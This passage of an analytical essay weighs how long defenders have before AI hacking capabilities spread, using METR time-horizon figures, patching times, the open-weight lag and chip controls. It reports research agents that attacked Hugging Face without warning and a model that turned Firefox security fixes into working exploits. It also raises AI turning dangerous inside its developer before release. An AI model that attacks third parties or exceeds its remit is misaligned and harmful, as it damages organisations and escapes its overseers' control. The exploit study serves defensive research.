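The leading companies may have a longer technical lead than the published lags suggest, which helps defenders who get early access to the models. But a hospital or water company without access doesn't benefit from a capability that a laboratory keeps secret, and may get less warning before it spreads. Outsiders also cannot easily check what is coming. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

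### An illustration with METR's doubling time

How much AI improves during a buffer also matters, because a defence designed for today's models may face much better ones. METR measures progress by the "time horizon", defined in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR estimates it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

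In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 over a six-month buffer (2^(6/3.6)).

Suppose the best closed model has a horizon of ten hours when a government begins work on a defence that takes 18 months to build and install. Suppose also that progress continues at this pace and open-weight models stay six months behind.

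| Months since the start | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 | 101 hours | 32 hours |
| 18 | 320 hours | 101 hours |

The defence takes three times as long as the buffer, so it is ready a year after anyone could download the original capability. By then, open-weight models can handle tasks about ten times as long as those the defence was designed to stop. A defence that works only against the original capability is therefore already obsolete. One that does not depend on the attacker's skill, such as a valve that a worker can close by hand, holds up much better.

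In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to METR's assumption. This supports using a steady doubling for tasks of several hours, but it is weaker evidence about tasks of several weeks.

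METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR pays to do them know as little about the background as a new employee would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

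This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do months of ordinary office work alone, but it is less reassuring for hacking. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a model can check its own progress, and developers can train it on millions of attempts. Models remain much weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful. Deciding whether a hospital can safely switch off a system overnight also takes judgement. AI may therefore improve faster at the attacker's work than at much of the defender's.

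### Slow institutions and quick attackers

The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI's economic effects also delay defence. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI tool for reading scans will not quickly adopt one for guarding its network, since both depend on the same committees, budget and overworked IT department.

Attackers face few of these obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt the technology. They therefore base their argument about misuse on resilience and the offence-defence balance, and use slow diffusion only to argue about jobs and growth. This position is consistent, but it requires institutions to adopt defences much faster than Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to adopt anything else.

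In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the AI safety non-profit SaferAI says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

He may exaggerate a little. Criminals also have to learn new tools, choose victims and launder the money, and many gangs have used the same methods for years because they still work. But a few quick learners are enough to start, and they can sell what they build to the rest.

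An experiment with the Firefox browser gives a sense of how little time defenders may have. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before it sends users the finished update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to steal files and passwords. Mozilla is skilled and fast and controls its own software, but it was still too slow in these tests. Publishing the code and the update closer together would fix much of this particular problem, and it is encouraging that one organisation can adopt this defence quickly.

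### Using the head start

Kapoor and Narayanan give three replies to the worry that defenders will have too little time: defenders can get access to new capabilities before attackers do, AI speeds up defence as well as attack, and restricting models would give defenders only a few more months. How long actual defences take to put in place is a useful check on all three.

| Defence | Time needed | Fits within six months? |
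|---|---|---|
| Trading halts for single shares after the Flash Crash | About five weeks | Yes |
| Installing a patch that already exists | Median of 43 days | Usually |
| Bringing the new US policy on DNA orders into full force | About 11 months | No |
| Testing sewage from 40% of Americans | About three years | No |
| Patching the November 2026 backlog of open-source flaws | Nearly four years at the recent pace | No |

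Project Glasswing is the best test of early access. Its partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Mozilla had time to repair its browser, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software needed much longer. Early access therefore worked best for organisations that could repair their own code, and most organisations never had early access.

AI shortens some steps far more than others. Suppose a hospital is exposed to a flaw for 60 days because the supplier takes 10 days to write a patch and the hospital takes 50 to test it, get approval and install it. If AI writes the patch ten times faster, the total falls to 51 days. An attacker who also needs 60 days, but spends 54 of them writing an exploit, would finish in about 11 days with the same speed-up. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why money for defence would do the most good if spent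 on testing, spare equipment and people who can install updates at night.

AI has already made some defensive work faster. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face analysed the attack by OpenAI's agents in hours instead of days. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim that Papadatos finds overstated, according to the same outlet. Delangue is right when one company can update a defence for everyone, as an email provider can with a spam filter, but his claim is overstated for organisations that each have to install and run the defence themselves.

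The measurements mostly support the claim that **restricting access to AI capabilities gives defenders only months**. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Epoch AI's estimate of four months for general capability is consistent with this, although the lag for hacking has sometimes been closer to seven. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seem to have reached a similar view. In June they warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep these capabilities from malicious actors.

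Even so, a few months would greatly help the first two defences in the table. An extra three months would let many organisations install patches before attackers could easily exploit the flaws. That delay would hardly help a sewage-testing network that needs three years, unless someone had started it well before the warning. Restriction and preparation are therefore more useful together than either is alone, because a delay only helps if defenders use it.

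A long delay also makes the eventual shock more sudden, as Narayanan warns in his slides. If open-weight models advance every six months, METR's doubling time implies that the length of task they can do grows 3.2 times at each step. If a government holds them back for two years and a frontier model then leaks, the length grows about 100 times at once. The total growth is the same, but with six-monthly advances organisations face four smaller shocks and can learn from each.

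However, two years is long enough to fix a great deal if the people who run critical systems know what the private models can do. Narayanan's argument is strongest against a restriction that makes everyone feel safe, and much weaker if the restriction has a published end date and a list of repairs to finish by then.

### When there may be no buffer

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Nobody could recall the open-weight copies, so defenders would have almost no buffer. It might also be extremely hard to change the security practices of the companies that run critical infrastructure. The slow patching of known flaws suggests that this concern is justified.

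Her strategy is also meant for misuse, which people have long experience of adapting to. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems more capable than people, because nobody has experience of adapting to such systems. A system like that could become dangerous inside the company that built it, before any release. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small example, since the agents that carried it out belonged to a research project and Hugging Face had no warning.

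Faster progress would make all this harder. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that nothing slows progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor think many things will.

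Even a milder acceleration would make it harder for defenders to keep up. If the leading companies moved twice as fast and their followers did not, each capability would still take about six months to spread, but twice as many new ones would arrive in that time. If the followers sped up too, the buffer for each capability would also shrink to about three months. A water company with one security specialist would struggle in either case.

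The best-known forecast of rapid acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research and soon has systems far more capable than people. Only that company has to adopt AI at first, so the scenario does not depend on hospitals or factories adopting it quickly.

The *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that summer in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed the claim that adoption in high-stakes work would be slow, because professionals such as doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots on the job. This is a fair point about individuals, but a doctor who can open a chatbot in a minute still can't replace the hospital's network. Informal adoption may even leave defenders worse off if staff give AI tools access to systems before anyone has checked that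 doing so is safe.

In November 2025, members of the two camps published their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do everything people can, and that it would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be bad, that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and that transparency and reporting are worthwhile.

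The statement narrows the dispute to when strong AGI will arrive and how much warning there will be. It also suggests that both camps could support requiring companies to tell governments early what their unreleased models can do. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a step towards this, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

### Whether chip controls buy time

A government may be able to slow the developers of open-weight models by restricting advanced chips. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Export controls could therefore delay when an open-weight developer matches a new frontier model, but they cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

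Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and some had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Citing unnamed sources, *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these overseas chips entirely.

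If chip controls slowed Moonshot's major releases from every six months to every year, they would add about three months to the buffer, assuming each release catches up with the closed models then on the market. The average time between a new frontier capability and Moonshot's next release would rise from three months to six. The controls would add more time if each release also did less to close the gap, and less time if Z.ai, DeepSeek or an American company published a comparable model first. Companies short of chips may also rely more on training their models on the outputs of American models, which chip controls do not prevent.

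Three more months would usefully extend a buffer of four to seven months. Most organisations would have time to install patches they already have, but not to complete an 18-month programme. The prediction is also conditional and second-hand, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in how Washington sees the effect of its rules.

The delay would also affect defenders. An organisation that needed an open-weight model to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did, would have to wait as long as criminals for a better one, unless companies with closed models gave it access to theirs sooner.
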